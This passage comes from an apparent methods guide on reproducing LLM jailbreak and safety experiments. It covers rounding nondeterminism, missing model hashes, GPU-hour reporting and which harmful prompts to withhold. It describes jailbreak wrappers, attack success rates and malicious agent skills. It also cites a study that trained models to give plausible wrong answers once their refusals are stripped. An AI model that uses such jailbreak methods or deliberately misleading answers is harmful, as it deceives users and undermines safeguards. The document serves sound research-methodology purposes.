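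At 8 bits, CodeLlama leaked the key in 14.3% of attempts when the model came from one source and 63.3% when it came from the other. Storing weights in 8 bits usually changes a model little, and the unquantised versions from the two sources differ by only about one percentage point. Something else in the package, perhaps the chat template, probably caused the gap, although the experiment does not isolate it. A log entry that reads "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" therefore also needs the publisher and the hash of the exact file.

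### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Two teams that use the same weights, engine and prompts can get different text even with the temperature set to zero. At that setting the model always picks the token with the highest score, but rounding can make the scores differ slightly between runs.

LLMs often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions:

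(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Each 1 in the first line is too small to change the total by itself, but the second line adds the 1s together first, and their sum is large enough to count. GPU software usually keeps running totals in a more precise format and rounds afterwards, which makes real errors much smaller than this one but doesn't eliminate them.

An LLM computes each token's score from sums of thousands of products. A GPU splits each sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and adds the subtotals. The split depends on the type of GPU and on the routine the software selects for the batch size, so a prompt may get slightly different scores when it runs alone than when it runs with 31 others. On a hosted service, the batch can include other customers' requests, which a researcher can neither control nor record.

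Most of these differences have no effect, because the highest-scoring token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can reverse their order. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so a one-step change in either score would make 12.5 and 12.5625 equal. Once the model picks a different token, that token becomes part of the input for every later one, so the two replies continue from different texts.

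Even rare reversals can change most long replies. If each token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, about 59% of 900-token replies (1 − 0.999^900) would contain at least one change, compared with about 10% of 100-token replies. The position of the change also matters. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so an early reversal may turn a refusal into compliance, while a late one may only change the wording.

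Some engines offer a batch-invariant mode, meant to give a prompt the same result whatever else is in the batch. Xu and Chen ran vLLM in this mode at temperature zero, with 32 requests at once. They repeated 800 calls for each of two small models on a single RTX 5090, and all 1,600 replies matched the originals token for token. Identical text is therefore a realistic goal on the same machine with the same software.

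Results are harder to match across different GPUs. Xu and Chen cite Yuan and colleagues (2025) and He with Thinking Machines Lab (2025) for the finding that numerical differences between hardware change the generated tokens even at temperature zero. They also mention Cooper and colleagues (2026), who report that GPU routines with a fixed order of additions give bit-for-bit identical results for one kind of model layer on three NVIDIA architectures. Xu and Chen's own software had no such routines.

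### Different text, same conclusion

Xu and Chen tested whether changing the GPU affects a study's findings. They ran the ageing model on an RTX 5090 in one study and on an RTX PRO 6000 in the next, with the same software environment, server mode, questions and requests. The replies differed in 57.6% of the 36,080 calls on the test questions and in 58.2% on a second set. When they sampled replies at a higher temperature with fixed seeds, about 67% differed.

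Accuracy differed between the GPUs by no more than 1.0 percentage point for any combination of settings and question set. Of the 54 confidence intervals for these differences, 2 excluded zero, and chance alone would produce two or three. Xu and Chen had fixed their decision rules before the first study, so they could apply them mechanically to the new outputs. They did this for 9 of the 19 main results for this model, and all 9 verdicts stayed the same.

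This is good evidence, but only for one small model and two GPUs of the same architecture, on questions with known answers. The rerun did not include the other ten results. Small changes in wording could matter more for replies to harmful requests, which are open-ended and need a judge to interpret them.

Accuracy can stay almost the same between runs even when many individual answers change. Xu and Chen ran the untuned version of the model on the same 799 general-knowledge questions in two studies, again on the two types of GPU. Accuracy was 0.384 in one study and 0.392 in the other, but the model was right in one run and wrong in the other on about 62 questions (7.8%). Roughly 34 answers must have changed from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong. Xu and Chen think the GPUs explain these changes but did not test this. SmolLM3-3B, which ran on an RTX 5090 both times, was right on the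 same questions in both runs.

This matters in security research because some studies depend on which attacks succeeded as well as how many. For example, a detector trained to predict success uses each verdict as a label. If 8% of the labels would change on another GPU, researchers should store the verdicts they used rather than expect others to regenerate them.

Sometimes the conclusion changes too. Latif and colleagues compared several ways of further training a small reasoning model to make it safer. They evaluated the same trained models twice, always taking the most likely token, with matching recorded settings. A method called GRPO gave an unsafe rate 3.0 points higher than the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points lower in the other, so the two evaluations disagree on whether it made the model safer. The cause must lie outside the recorded settings, possibly in rounding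 or in the hosted model that served as the judge.

They then sampled eight replies to each of 200 prompts and calculated confidence intervals across the prompts. GRPO's difference shrank to −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.6, so the earlier results had opposite signs because there was no clear effect. Their own method, ESPG, lowered the unsafe rate by 5.5 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 7.6. It had also beaten its closest rival in both earlier evaluations, by 7.0 and 2.5 points.

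To judge whether a conclusion will survive a rerun, a reader should therefore compare the size of the effect with the variation between runs. Luo and colleagues measured that variation for their reversed ranking by generating five more sets of replies at temperature 1, with recorded seeds. On Llama, a successful attack had originally outscored a failed one in 22% of pairs, where 50% would mean no relation. In the new sets the figure was between 17.5% and 25.7%, so the reversal did not depend on the exact wording of the replies.

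A hardware log lets a checker judge whether a difference in text between runs is surprising. A difference is normal on another type of GPU, but on the same GPU in batch-invariant mode it suggests that the prompt, the weights or the software has changed.

### How records go missing

Latif and colleagues kept a thorough hardware and software log but did not record the most important field, the exact version of the model they trained. The log lists eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, the driver (580.95.05), the CUDA version (12.8), the Python version (3.12.3) and twelve packages with their versions. They loaded the model, VibeThinker-3B, from a local cache in whatever version was then the default, and "no immutable Hugging Face commit hash was recorded". They note that exact reconstruction requires that cache or its hash. They also did not release the trained weights, so nobody can start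 from the finished models instead.

The model version is easy to leave out because the code runs without it. The download library fetches the current version and reuses that copy from then on. Adding the commit hash to the line that loads the model pins the version and records it.

In a separate comparison of existing models, Latif and colleagues did not record fixed versions for the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. For the three commercial models, they recorded names such as "gpt-5.5", but no dated snapshots or times for individual calls. They disclose these gaps in their appendix, and researchers who publish no such disclosure may have kept fewer records.

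Code can go missing in the same way. One of their training programs loads part of its code from a package installed on the machine. The public repository has an older version of that code. It lacks functions that the program calls, and it accepts four inputs where the program supplies six. Readers can rebuild the method from its equations, but they can't inspect the code that produced the figures. A commit hash of the repository would not have revealed the mismatch, so the log needs hashes of the installed files.

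A record can also be made too late. Xu and Chen preregistered their fourth study, fixing its questions and rules in advance. But they did not commit the request hashes before the first call of the replication stage, so they downgraded all of the study's results from tests to descriptions. A hash made afterwards identifies the requests, but it can't show that the researchers had settled on them before seeing any replies.

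Luo and colleagues had all their records, but some were matched to the wrong requests. Their program could resume an interrupted run from saved results, but it checked only how many results the file contained. After a pilot run with fewer requests, the full run reused the pilot's results as the start of its own list. The full list had more benign requests at the front, so the saved results for harmful requests were paired with the wrong requests. If the pilot had s requests of each kind and the full run had B, the results were off by 2(B − s) places. The error affected 240 replies and 320 detector scores.

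Luo and colleagues could prove that some scores were attached to the wrong requests because the detector scores prompts one at a time and always gives the same prompt the same score. Scores for the same request should therefore have been identical across experiments. Where they differed, the score belonged to a request a fixed number of places further down the list. One stage of the program was unaffected because it stored its results by request identifier, and they repaired the other stages in the same way. Of the 15 result rows they regenerated, 10 were identical to the originals, and no conclusion changed.

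Hong and colleagues follow the safer design throughout their released data, which contain 166,200 records of replies to harmful requests and 25,800 for ordinary tasks. Each record contains its own sample identifier, output, settings, number of queries and judge configuration, so it still makes sense if someone sorts the file or extracts part of it. A reader can also follow one request through the plain, attacked and defended runs, and find cases in which a defence turned a safe reply into a harmful one, which an average would hide. The fields they list do not include the GPU, the driver or the library versions, so records like these still need a hardware log.

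### What researchers can recover later

Some missing fields survive in places that nobody thought of as a log.

| Missing field | Where it may survive | When it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash of a downloaded model | The local cache, which names its folders after commits | Someone has cleared the cache and the repository has changed since |
| Library versions | A container image, or the environment if it is still installed | Someone has upgraded or deleted the environment |
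| GPU type and driver | The cluster's job and maintenance records | The cluster has deleted them |
| Snapshot of a hosted model | The raw API responses, which often name the model that answered | The program saved only the text |
| Dates of hosted calls | The provider's usage and billing records | The account has closed |
| Seed | The program's code or its saved settings | The program never set one |
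| Other requests in a hosted batch | Nowhere that a customer can look | From the start |

If the cache is gone, researchers can check the repository's history. If the weight files have not changed since their first upload, only one version is possible and the missing hash does not matter. If several versions are possible, researchers can run some stored prompts through each and compare the replies with the originals. A version that reproduces long replies exactly is very likely the right one, provided the test uses the original type of GPU and the original engine in batch-invariant mode. The test is much weaker on another type of GPU, because even the right version may produce different text for more than half of the prompts.

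A downloaded model stays available as long as someone keeps a copy, which researchers can verify with a hash. Once a provider withdraws a hosted snapshot, nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment, even with a complete log. Researchers can still recompute the figures from stored verdicts, have a judge reassess the stored replies, or attempt a replication on another model. The jump from 4.63% to 16.11% between two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots shows why a successor can't replace the original.

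The judge may be a hosted model too. Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade replies during training and again in the final test. Once the provider withdraws such a judge, later researchers can no longer measure a new defence on the same scale. The original researchers can prepare for this while the judge is still available by grading the same replies with a downloadable judge and publishing how often the two agree. This requires keeping the text of the replies.

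## Counting and reporting GPU-hours

A hardware log identifies the machine, but a reader also needs to know how much of its time the experiment took. Researchers usually give this in GPU-hours. They add up every job, meaning each separate run that a cluster or cloud provider starts and stops:

GPU-hours = sum over all jobs of (GPUs allocated × hours elapsed)

A job that holds four GPUs for twelve hours counts as 48 GPU-hours. The count is the same even if the program used only one GPU or spent the first two hours downloading a model, because nobody else could use the GPUs during those twelve hours.

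Someone planning a rerun can use a GPU-hour count to judge whether they have the resources for it, and someone comparing two attacks or defences can use it to check whether the better one simply had more computing time. Few papers give enough information for either, at least in software engineering, judging by Williams and colleagues' counts.

### Four quantities that are not GPU-hours

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can differ from GPU-hours |
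|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Share of the allocated time in which a GPU is computing | A program can hold a GPU for ten hours and keep it busy for two |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Additions and multiplications that the calculation needs | The same number takes longer on some GPUs, and with some software, than on others |
| Energy | Electricity used, in kilowatt-hours | It depends on the GPU's power draw, the rest of the machine and the cooling |
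| Price | Money paid | It changes with the provider and the date, and a university may charge its own researchers nothing |

FLOPs cause the most confusion, because authors often use them to compare how much compute methods need. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed a less compute-intensive way to train LLM-based classifiers to withstand attacks. They used a standard rule to estimate the compute it needs. Running a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 2ND operations, and a full training pass, which also works out how to change the weights, takes about 6ND.

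By this rule, their method needed 41% fewer operations per training step than the standard method on Qwen2.5-3B (39.2 trillion instead of 66.4 trillion). When they timed the main part of the computation, it was only 12.7% faster. On a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, the two savings almost matched, at 31.5% and 31.8%. They attribute the difference on Qwen to overhead that the rule doesn't count, such as starting GPU routines and moving data in memory. A time budget for Qwen based on the operation count would have overstated the saving by more than a factor of three.

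GPU-hours don't show how much memory a job needs. On Qwen, the standard method used up to 56.4 GB and the new one 14.8 GB. A lab with 48 GB GPUs could not run the standard method on a single GPU with those settings, however many hours it had.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

The attack success rate rises with the number of attempts per request, so one team may report a higher rate than another only because it could pay for more attempts. Similarly, a defence can score better only because it was trained for longer.

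He and colleagues give enough detail to show how hard a fair comparison is. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews and measured how often an attack made it misclassify a review that it had got right before. These are the results for one attack:

| Training method | Estimated operations per step, in trillions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% |
| CAT | 185 | 8% |
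| LAT, the standard method above | 167 | 2% |
| Their own method | 140 | 15% |

The new method needs 16% fewer operations than LAT, but the attack succeeds 13 percentage points more often. The table reports each method at only one computing budget, so it is unknown whether the new method would match LAT if given the same amount of computing. R2D2 is even harder to judge because the researchers chose its number of training rounds for each model according to the computing time available (five for Llama), and they note that more rounds might have improved it. The operations are also counted per step, so the total computation for training depends on how many steps each method takes.

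The number of rounds is also a poor guide to how much compute an attack uses. In the same study, one test attack ran for 10 rounds, while another ran for up to 500 because each of its rounds used much less compute. According to the study's description, the 10 rounds required about 1,280 runs of the model, plus some extra calculation, and the 500 rounds required at most 500 runs.

### Which jobs to include

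Authors have to decide which jobs to include in the formula. The total for the final runs shows how much compute is needed to rerun the published experiments. The total for the whole project also includes pilots, tuning and failures, so it is a better guide for a team planning a replication, which will have to tune its own settings and will have failed runs of its own. Authors should report both totals and label them, because readers can't tell which total a single unlabelled figure represents.

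A project's GPU-hour total should include failed jobs, completed runs that the authors later excluded, and runs they repeated after finding a bug.

In a study that involves no training, most of the compute goes to generating replies and judging them. If the judge runs on the researchers' own GPUs, they should report its GPU-hours separately, because someone who has the stored replies may want to repeat only the judging, which can take far less compute than generating the replies again.

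Authors should report calls to hosted models by usage and price rather than in GPU-hours. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how training on reasoning problems can make a model less safe, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the replies to 300 harmful prompts. The judging ran on the provider's hardware, and customers can't see how many GPUs it took or for how long. Converting tokens into GPU-hours would therefore mean guessing what hardware the provider used.

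Mixed GPU types need a line each, because an hour on a fast GPU buys more computing than an hour on a slow one. Authors who want a single figure can time the same short job on every type and convert:

equivalent hours = sum over GPU types of (hours on that type × its speed relative to a reference type)

If an experiment uses 100 hours on the reference GPU type and 300 hours on a type half as fast, the total is 100 + 150 = 250 equivalent hours. The paper should also report the hours for each type, because their relative speed depends on the job. A ratio measured during training may not hold when the model generates text.

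### Taking the count from records

Many university clusters use a scheduler called Slurm, which records how long each job ran and how many GPUs it held. Its `sacct` command prints the run time in seconds as `ElapsedRaw` and includes the GPU count in `AllocTRES`. Multiplying each job's run time by its GPU count, adding up the results and dividing by 3,600 gives the total GPU-hours.

Slurm normally lists a job and its steps on separate lines, so adding up every line counts the same time more than once. The option `-X` keeps one line per job. If the scheduler restarted a job, the list may show only the latest attempt, and the option `-D` adds the earlier ones. Starting the name of every job in a project with the same word makes it easier to tell a year later which jobs belonged to which paper. Researchers should export the list as soon as the project ends, before the cluster deletes it.

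Cloud providers usually bill from the moment a customer starts a machine until they shut it down. The billed hours therefore include time spent downloading files and installing software, as well as idle time, such as when a machine is left on overnight by mistake. If the provider bills by the machine, the number of GPU-hours is the billed hours multiplied by the number of GPUs in the machine.

When some records are missing, a range is more honest than a single number. Suppose the surviving records add up to 300 GPU-hours and 20 single-GPU runs have no record. If similar runs took between 2 and 3.5 hours, the missing ones add 40 to 70 GPU-hours, for a total of 340 to 370. If there are no similar runs, the timestamps of the output files give a minimum running time for each job, and the time limit the researchers set gives a maximum, because the scheduler stops a job that reaches it. The paper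 should state which part of the total comes from records and which part is estimated.

### A total from billing records

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) published an unusually complete account of their GPU use in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained small models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and compared full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which freezes those weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each run used one rented RTX 4090 GPU. The whole project used 109 GPU-hours and cost $88.60. The table groups the hours they published.

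| Part of the project | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 90 runs in which the model learned only to label prompts | 20.86 | 19% |
| 20 runs in which it also learned to write a reason | 22.06 | 20% |
| Untrained models, for comparison | 2.19 | 2% |
| **Main experiment** | **45.11** | **41%** |
| Pilots, follow-up experiments, preparation of training data, setup and downloads | about 64 | 59% |

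If the paper had reported only the main experiment, it would have left out more than half of the computing time. It calls the 45.11 hours "training runs", although 2.19 of them were used for models the researchers did not train, a small slip that the breakdown makes easy to spot. It sensibly lists 8.65 hours of early pilots on a laptop separately, because a laptop hour is not comparable to an hour on a rented GPU.

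In the breakdown, runs that only labelled prompts took about 14 minutes on average, and runs that also wrote reasons took about 66. Alderete and colleagues had planned fewer of the longer runs because generating text takes more time. They later excluded 2 of the 20 longer runs because too many of the generated texts reached the length limit, but the table still includes both. They also repeated 15 runs after finding that part of the model had stayed untrained. They don't specify whether the main experiment's hours cover the original runs or the repeats.

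The main experiment's total of 45 hours is not enough to budget for a check of the paper's central result. In that experiment, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about two percentage points on one of the two model types. A follow-up used the same search to choose the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) for both methods, and the difference disappeared. Someone who budgeted only 45 hours could reproduce the original gap but have no time left for the follow-up that explains it. The search took 60 runs and the repeated comparison 30. The paper doesn't report the hours for these 90 runs, but similar runs in the main experiment took 14 minutes each, which suggests a total of about 21 hours. The real figure is probably lower, because the search tested its models on a small set of prompts.

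The average price was about 81 cents per GPU-hour, so rerunning the main experiment would cost about $37 if prices stay the same. The hours also allow a rough estimate of energy use. An RTX 4090 draws up to about 450 watts, so the GPUs used at most about 49 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the machines or their cooling.

### A total from a calculation

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, studied how small changes to a prompt affect the attack success rate. They tested seven downloadable models on 520 harmful requests, using a cluster of machines with A100 GPUs. They estimated the time for each stage:

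| Stage | Published calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for text to add to the requests in one of the attacks | 148 × 6 prompt configurations × 3 text lengths | 2,664 |
| An attack that tries 100 versions of each request | None given | 1,831 |
| Running the other three attacks and judging the replies | None given | 110 |
| **Total** | | **4,605** |

The total follows from its inputs, but one of them seems to be wrong. Machado and colleagues explain the 148 hours as 8 for Llama 3 and 20 for each of the other models. There are six other models, which gives 8 + 6 × 20 = 128. Reaching 148 would require a seventh, so they may have miscounted or included a model that they later dropped. With 128, the search takes 2,304 hours and the total falls by 360 hours to 4,245.

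The unit is a bigger problem, because the paper uses "hours" and never "GPU-hours". The figures must be sums over parallel jobs, unless the team spent 192 days running one job after another. The most likely reading is that each job used one GPU, for a total of 4,245 to 4,605 GPU-hours, because the team limited the study to models that fit on a single A100. If each job instead reserved a whole eight-GPU machine, the total would be about 34,000 to 37,000 GPU-hours. A sentence in the appendix giving the number of GPUs reserved per job would have settled this.

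The paper also doesn't state whether the 1,831 hours include judging. That attack required a lot of it, because a judge model scored every version of each request to select the most harmful reply. The paper doesn't mention pilots or failed runs either.

Despite these gaps, the account is useful to someone planning a rerun. The search makes up more than half of the total, and anyone who has the text it found can skip it, which leaves 1,941 hours. Machado and colleagues release their data and tools only on request, to people with a legitimate need, so whether a team has enough compute for the rerun may depend on whether it is given the files.

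### Estimates and admitted gaps

He and colleagues estimate that their whole project took about 800 GPU-hours. They used three types of GPU (H200, L40S and RTX A6000), and the type varied from run to run because they shared a cluster with others. They don't split the 800 hours by type or by experiment. The total shows that the project took far more than a weekend on one GPU, but it is too vague for a budget. If an H200 were three times as fast as an RTX A6000, 800 hours on an H200 would correspond to 2,400 on an RTX A6000. The cluster's records probably list which machine ran each job, so He and colleagues may still be able to supply the split.

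The researchers disclose the mix of GPUs they used, so readers know not to estimate the cost by multiplying 800 GPU-hours by the rental price of an H200. If they had named only their best GPU, the statement would have looked more precise but misled readers.

Authors with even fewer records can still help by saying what they didn't log. Readers who see "We did not log the run time of the judging stage" know that the total is a minimum, and which stage to time on a small sample before committing to a rerun. If a paper omits the stage without comment, readers can't tell whether the authors counted it elsewhere, ran it on a hosted model or forgot it. A precise total without an explanation can do more harm than an admitted gap, because people are likely to rely on it. If Machado and colleagues had printed only "4,605 hours", nobody could have found the extra 360.

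### What the checklists ask

Some venues now require authors to answer questions about computing. The 2025 NeurIPS checklist asks whether the paper gives enough information about the computing resources for each experiment, including processor type, memory and run time. Its guidelines request the amount of computing for each run and an estimated total. They also ask authors to disclose whether the full project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs.

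ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, has its own checklist. One question covers the number of parameters in the models, the total computing budget (for example, GPU-hours) and the infrastructure. Authors do not have to separate final runs from pilots, so they can report a single compute total and still answer "yes".

The account by Alderete and colleagues would satisfy both checklists. Machado and colleagues' total would probably be enough for ACL Rolling Review, but it does not answer the NeurIPS question about preliminary runs. The paper by He and colleagues gives a figure for the full project but no hours for individual experiments. Reviewers should look for the figures in the paper, because a "yes" on a checklist may be wrong, as it was in ten of the papers that Opritoiu used.

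Authors can answer these questions more easily if their software keeps the count. AdversariaLLM, a 2025 toolbox for testing how well models resist jailbreaks, tracks compute as it runs, so researchers don't have to reconstruct how much an attack used. Such tracking covers only the toolbox's own work, so it misses jobs that crash before the toolbox starts, GPUs that sit idle after it finishes, and anything other programs run. Researchers should therefore compare its total with the scheduler's or the cloud provider's. A large difference usually means that GPUs stood idle or that someone forgot to count some jobs.

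## Deciding which harmful text to withhold, and what that costs

Some of the text from an attack experiment could help a stranger do harm, whereas publishing a driver version or a GPU-hour total puts nobody at risk. Authors therefore have to decide which parts of the text to release and to whom, and each restriction prevents outsiders from making some kind of check.

An attack experiment involves the request, the wrapper around it and the model's response. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that a working wrapper is riskier to share than a response, because people can use it with any request, while a response helps with only one. When authors write only "we removed harmful content", readers can't tell which of the three is missing.

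### Six ways to release the text

The table lists the options from most open to most closed. Every row except the last assumes that the authors publish a verdict for every item.

| Option | Who can recompute | Who can rerun | Who can replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Anyone who can still reach the model | Anyone, with the old prompts for comparison |
| Gated access: someone vets applicants under stated rules | Anyone | Approved applicants | Anyone, but only approved applicants can compare prompts |
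| Release on request: the authors decide case by case | Anyone | People to whom the authors send the files | Anyone, but only those people can compare prompts |
| Redacted or paraphrased text | Anyone | Nobody, unless the original text is public elsewhere | Anyone, guided by what remains visible |
| Identifiers only | Anyone | Anyone for items from a public dataset, nobody for the rest | Anyone, from the paper's description |
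| Totals only | Anyone, but only sums and percentages of the totals | Nobody | Anyone, from the paper's description |

Even with the most closed release, another team can replicate the study if the paper describes the method well, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose the team's new prompts fail where the originals succeeded. If the team could run the originals on its own set-up and they worked, it would know that its new prompts were weaker. If the originals failed too, the cause would probably be the model or the settings. Without the originals, the team can't tell which explanation is right.

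Gated access tends to last longer than release on request because it has rules and someone responsible for applying them. Release on request works only while the authors read their email and still have the files.

One release can combine several of these options. For their USENIX Security paper *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) replaced the prompts in their public dataset with hashes, offered the originals on request and gave the artefact reviewers a decryption key.

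Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, has a more elaborate policy. He trained downloadable models to behave normally until someone strips out their refusals, and then to answer hazardous requests with plausible mistakes. His test material therefore includes answers about chemical and biological weapons. This is how he plans to divide it:

| Material | Access |
|---|---|
| Training and evaluation code, settings, numeric verdicts, scores | Public |
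| Manifests (lists of the items in a release, with hashes) for the data, the splits and the attacks | Public |
| Full text of the judge's scoring rules, worked examples of procedures | Vetted researchers |
| Hazardous answers, falsified answers used in training, model weights, unpublished attack details | Withheld |

Outsiders could recompute Russinovich's statistics from the numeric verdicts, but they could not repeat the exact training runs or judge the answers again. He acknowledges that "public code alone does not reproduce those artifacts". The release had no final location when he wrote the policy, so the policy describes a planned release.

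Russinovich also prints excerpts from answers by an unprotected model and a protected one, with the critical details blanked out of the unprotected model's answers. Readers can compare tone and layout, but they can't judge whether the blanked details were correct, even though the study measures correctness.

In a side experiment, Russinovich trained a model to write a harmless marker word, and his software saved only the counts, not the replies. In one version, the word appeared for all 64 training prompts and all 101 new ones. He points out that nobody can reconstruct the replies from these counts, which don't show how long the replies were or whether the model also refused. Even he can't check. Authors who publish only totals should at least keep the full records.

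### Why a rerun needs the exact words

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the wrappers alone raised the attack success rate from 5% to 27%. If the wrappers were withheld, a checker using the same model, judge and 100 requests would probably get a rate near 5% and might report that the result had failed to reproduce.

A placeholder makes the problem worse because the experiment still runs. If a file contains "[removed]" in place of a request, the model may output a clarifying question, which the judge classifies as safe. After 100 such rows, the program reports an attack success rate of 0%, but that rate measures responses to the placeholder instead of the original requests. A program should stop with an error when it finds a placeholder.

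Paraphrases cause errors that are harder to spot. If the authors replace the name of a substance with "a dangerous chemical", the model may give a vaguer answer, which the judge scores as harmless. The model may also be more likely to answer, because the request no longer contains anything it has learned to refuse. The checker can't tell which way the paraphrase moved the result.

Leaving the withheld rows out of a rerun doesn't solve the problem either, because authors don't choose them at random. Suppose an attack succeeds on 27 of 100 requests, and the authors withhold the 20 most dangerous, of which the model answered only 2. The attack then succeeds on 25 of the remaining 80, or 31%. A checker who reruns those 80 should compare the new rate with 31% rather than the published 27%, but can do so only if the authors identify the removed rows and publish the verdict for each.

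Authors sometimes release the program that generated the wrappers instead of the wrappers. Others can then test the method, but a program that makes random choices will usually produce different wrappers. Without the finished prompts, they also have to repeat the search, which can be expensive. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that one automated attack sent 256,000 queries, or about 17 million tokens, to a model for each request.

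### Other checks that need the text

Besides rerunning an experiment, researchers can use stored prompts to test something that didn't exist when it was first run. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded against undefended models and sent them to the same models with defences added. On Vicuna, a downloadable model, one set's success rate fell from 80% of requests to 4% once a defence was in place. They warn that such tests can make a defence look better than it is, because a real attacker would adapt the prompts to it. This is still an easy first test, and it requires the prompts themselves rather than just their hashes.

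People also need the responses to apply another judge. Russinovich's main judge was GPT-4.1, which checked whether an answer contained a mistake serious enough to make the procedure fail. He then had an expert label 140 of the answers without seeing GPT-4.1's verdicts. The expert could not decide on 39. Among the rest, the expert confirmed 86% of the serious mistakes GPT-4.1 had found, but also found serious mistakes in about 40% of the answers it had passed. Some of those answers came from unprotected models, which were therefore less reliable than GPT-4.1's verdicts had suggested. When Russinovich adjusted for the expert's verdicts, the estimated benefit of his defence fell to roughly half, though it remained positive.

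This is the best evidence here of what outsiders lose when responses are withheld. With only the numeric verdicts, they could have confirmed every percentage in the original analysis without learning that a stricter judge would halve the main effect. They depend on the author to run that check and report the result, as he did. According to the paper's ethics appendix, the blinded rater was an author, and labelling by outsiders still awaits advice from an ethics board.

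Researchers who have the harmful text may still be unable to get a second model to judge it. Russinovich sent 220 answers to GPT-5.5, and the provider's content filter blocked 16% of them, mostly the worst ones. Two attempts with Claude Opus models produced verdicts for only 64% and 42% of the answers, because the models or their safety systems refused the rest. A team that obtains dangerous responses may therefore need a judge it can run on its own machines.

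If the requests are withheld, readers can't check the labels. Souly and colleagues read several public sets of supposedly forbidden requests and found some that don't belong there. One asks about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places. GPT-4 readily answered it, so researchers may credit an attack with a success that needed no attack. Another asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Nobody could have found these problems in a list of identifiers, each labelled only "harmful".

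Readers also need the text of the requests to spot repeats. AdvBench, a popular public set of 520 requests, contains 24 that ask for instructions for making a bomb. An attack that works on that topic can add up to 4.6 percentage points to its success rate from what is almost a single request.

Hashes can reveal some repetition, and *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much. The researchers collected 8,414 malicious "skills" from 11 public sources. Skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, that people install to extend an LLM agent.

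| How they compared the items | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Hash of each item's content | 852 surplus exact copies, leaving 7,562 items |
| Text after removing differences in formatting | 23 more surplus copies, leaving 7,539 |
| Similarity between texts | 4,588 families of related items |

If every source had published the same kind of hash for each item, outsiders could have found the 852 exact copies without seeing any text. They would have missed the 23 copies with different formatting, because one extra space changes a hash. They also could not have grouped the items into families. Comparing malicious and benign items also revealed 34 that one source labelled malicious and another benign. Wang and colleagues left these out of their main tests.

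Wang and colleagues' best detector scored 0.932, where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.916 when they kept families of related malicious items from appearing in both the training and the test data, and to 0.665 when they tested it on sources it had not seen in training. Near-copies were therefore a minor problem in this dataset, but the researchers needed the text to establish that.

### Which prompts a checker can fetch again

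Withholding a prompt hinders replication much less if the prompt comes from a public dataset. The authors can give the dataset's name and version, the item's identifier and a hash of the text. Anyone repeating the experiment can then download the dataset, find the item, confirm that the hash matches and use the exact prompt. The paper's release doesn't need to contain any harmful text.

Publishing only identifiers doesn't work for prompts that the authors wrote themselves. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 45 come from earlier datasets and 55 are new. StrongREJECT, the test set that Souly and colleagues released, has 92 requests from earlier sources and 221 of its own. Both projects published all their requests. If they had published only identifiers, a checker could have recovered at most 45 requests from JailbreakBench and 92 from StrongREJECT, and only those copied without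 changes.

Wrappers complicate the count because an attack often combines a public request with a new wrapper. A paper may truthfully state that all its requests come from public benchmarks, even though the text the model received exists nowhere else. Authors should therefore record the origins of the request and the wrapper separately.

Russinovich makes a similar division in his study. He took his hazardous requests from public safety benchmarks, so others can probably fetch many of them again using his manifests. The models' answers are new, and he withholds them.

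Public sources can also disappear. Chao and colleagues say they built an archive partly because websites where users shared jailbreak prompts had gone offline. An identifier that points to a dead website is no better than a deleted prompt. Before relying on a public source, authors should check that it has a permanent archive and a fixed version.

When Wang and colleagues assembled their collection, two of their sources had published labels and descriptions of malicious skills but not the skills themselves. The original researchers supplied old copies, from which Wang and colleagues recovered 157 items from one source and 79 from the other, but they could not resolve four cases from the second source. They also record separately whether an item belongs in the benchmark and whether they have permission to redistribute it, so a restriction on sharing doesn't silently change what they tested.

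Their experience supports release on request, since the files did arrive. But the arrangement is fragile, because all 236 items would have been unavailable to later detection studies if the original researchers had deleted their copies or declined to help.

### A failed reproduction with the prompt in hand

A published attack can fail to reproduce even when its prompt is available, and StrongREJECT began with such a case. A 2023 paper by Yong and colleagues had reported that one of its attacks succeeded against GPT-4 for 43% of requests. As an example, it gave a prompt asking how to build an explosive device and the beginning of GPT-4's reply, which seemed to comply.

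Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same prompt. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) recall in a later article, *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, that the first few sentences looked like a successful replication. The rest of the reply only told the user to plan the device, gather materials, put the parts together and test the result, without any detail that would help someone make a bomb. Souly and colleagues print three equally vague replies from one GPT-4 snapshot and report similar results from a second.

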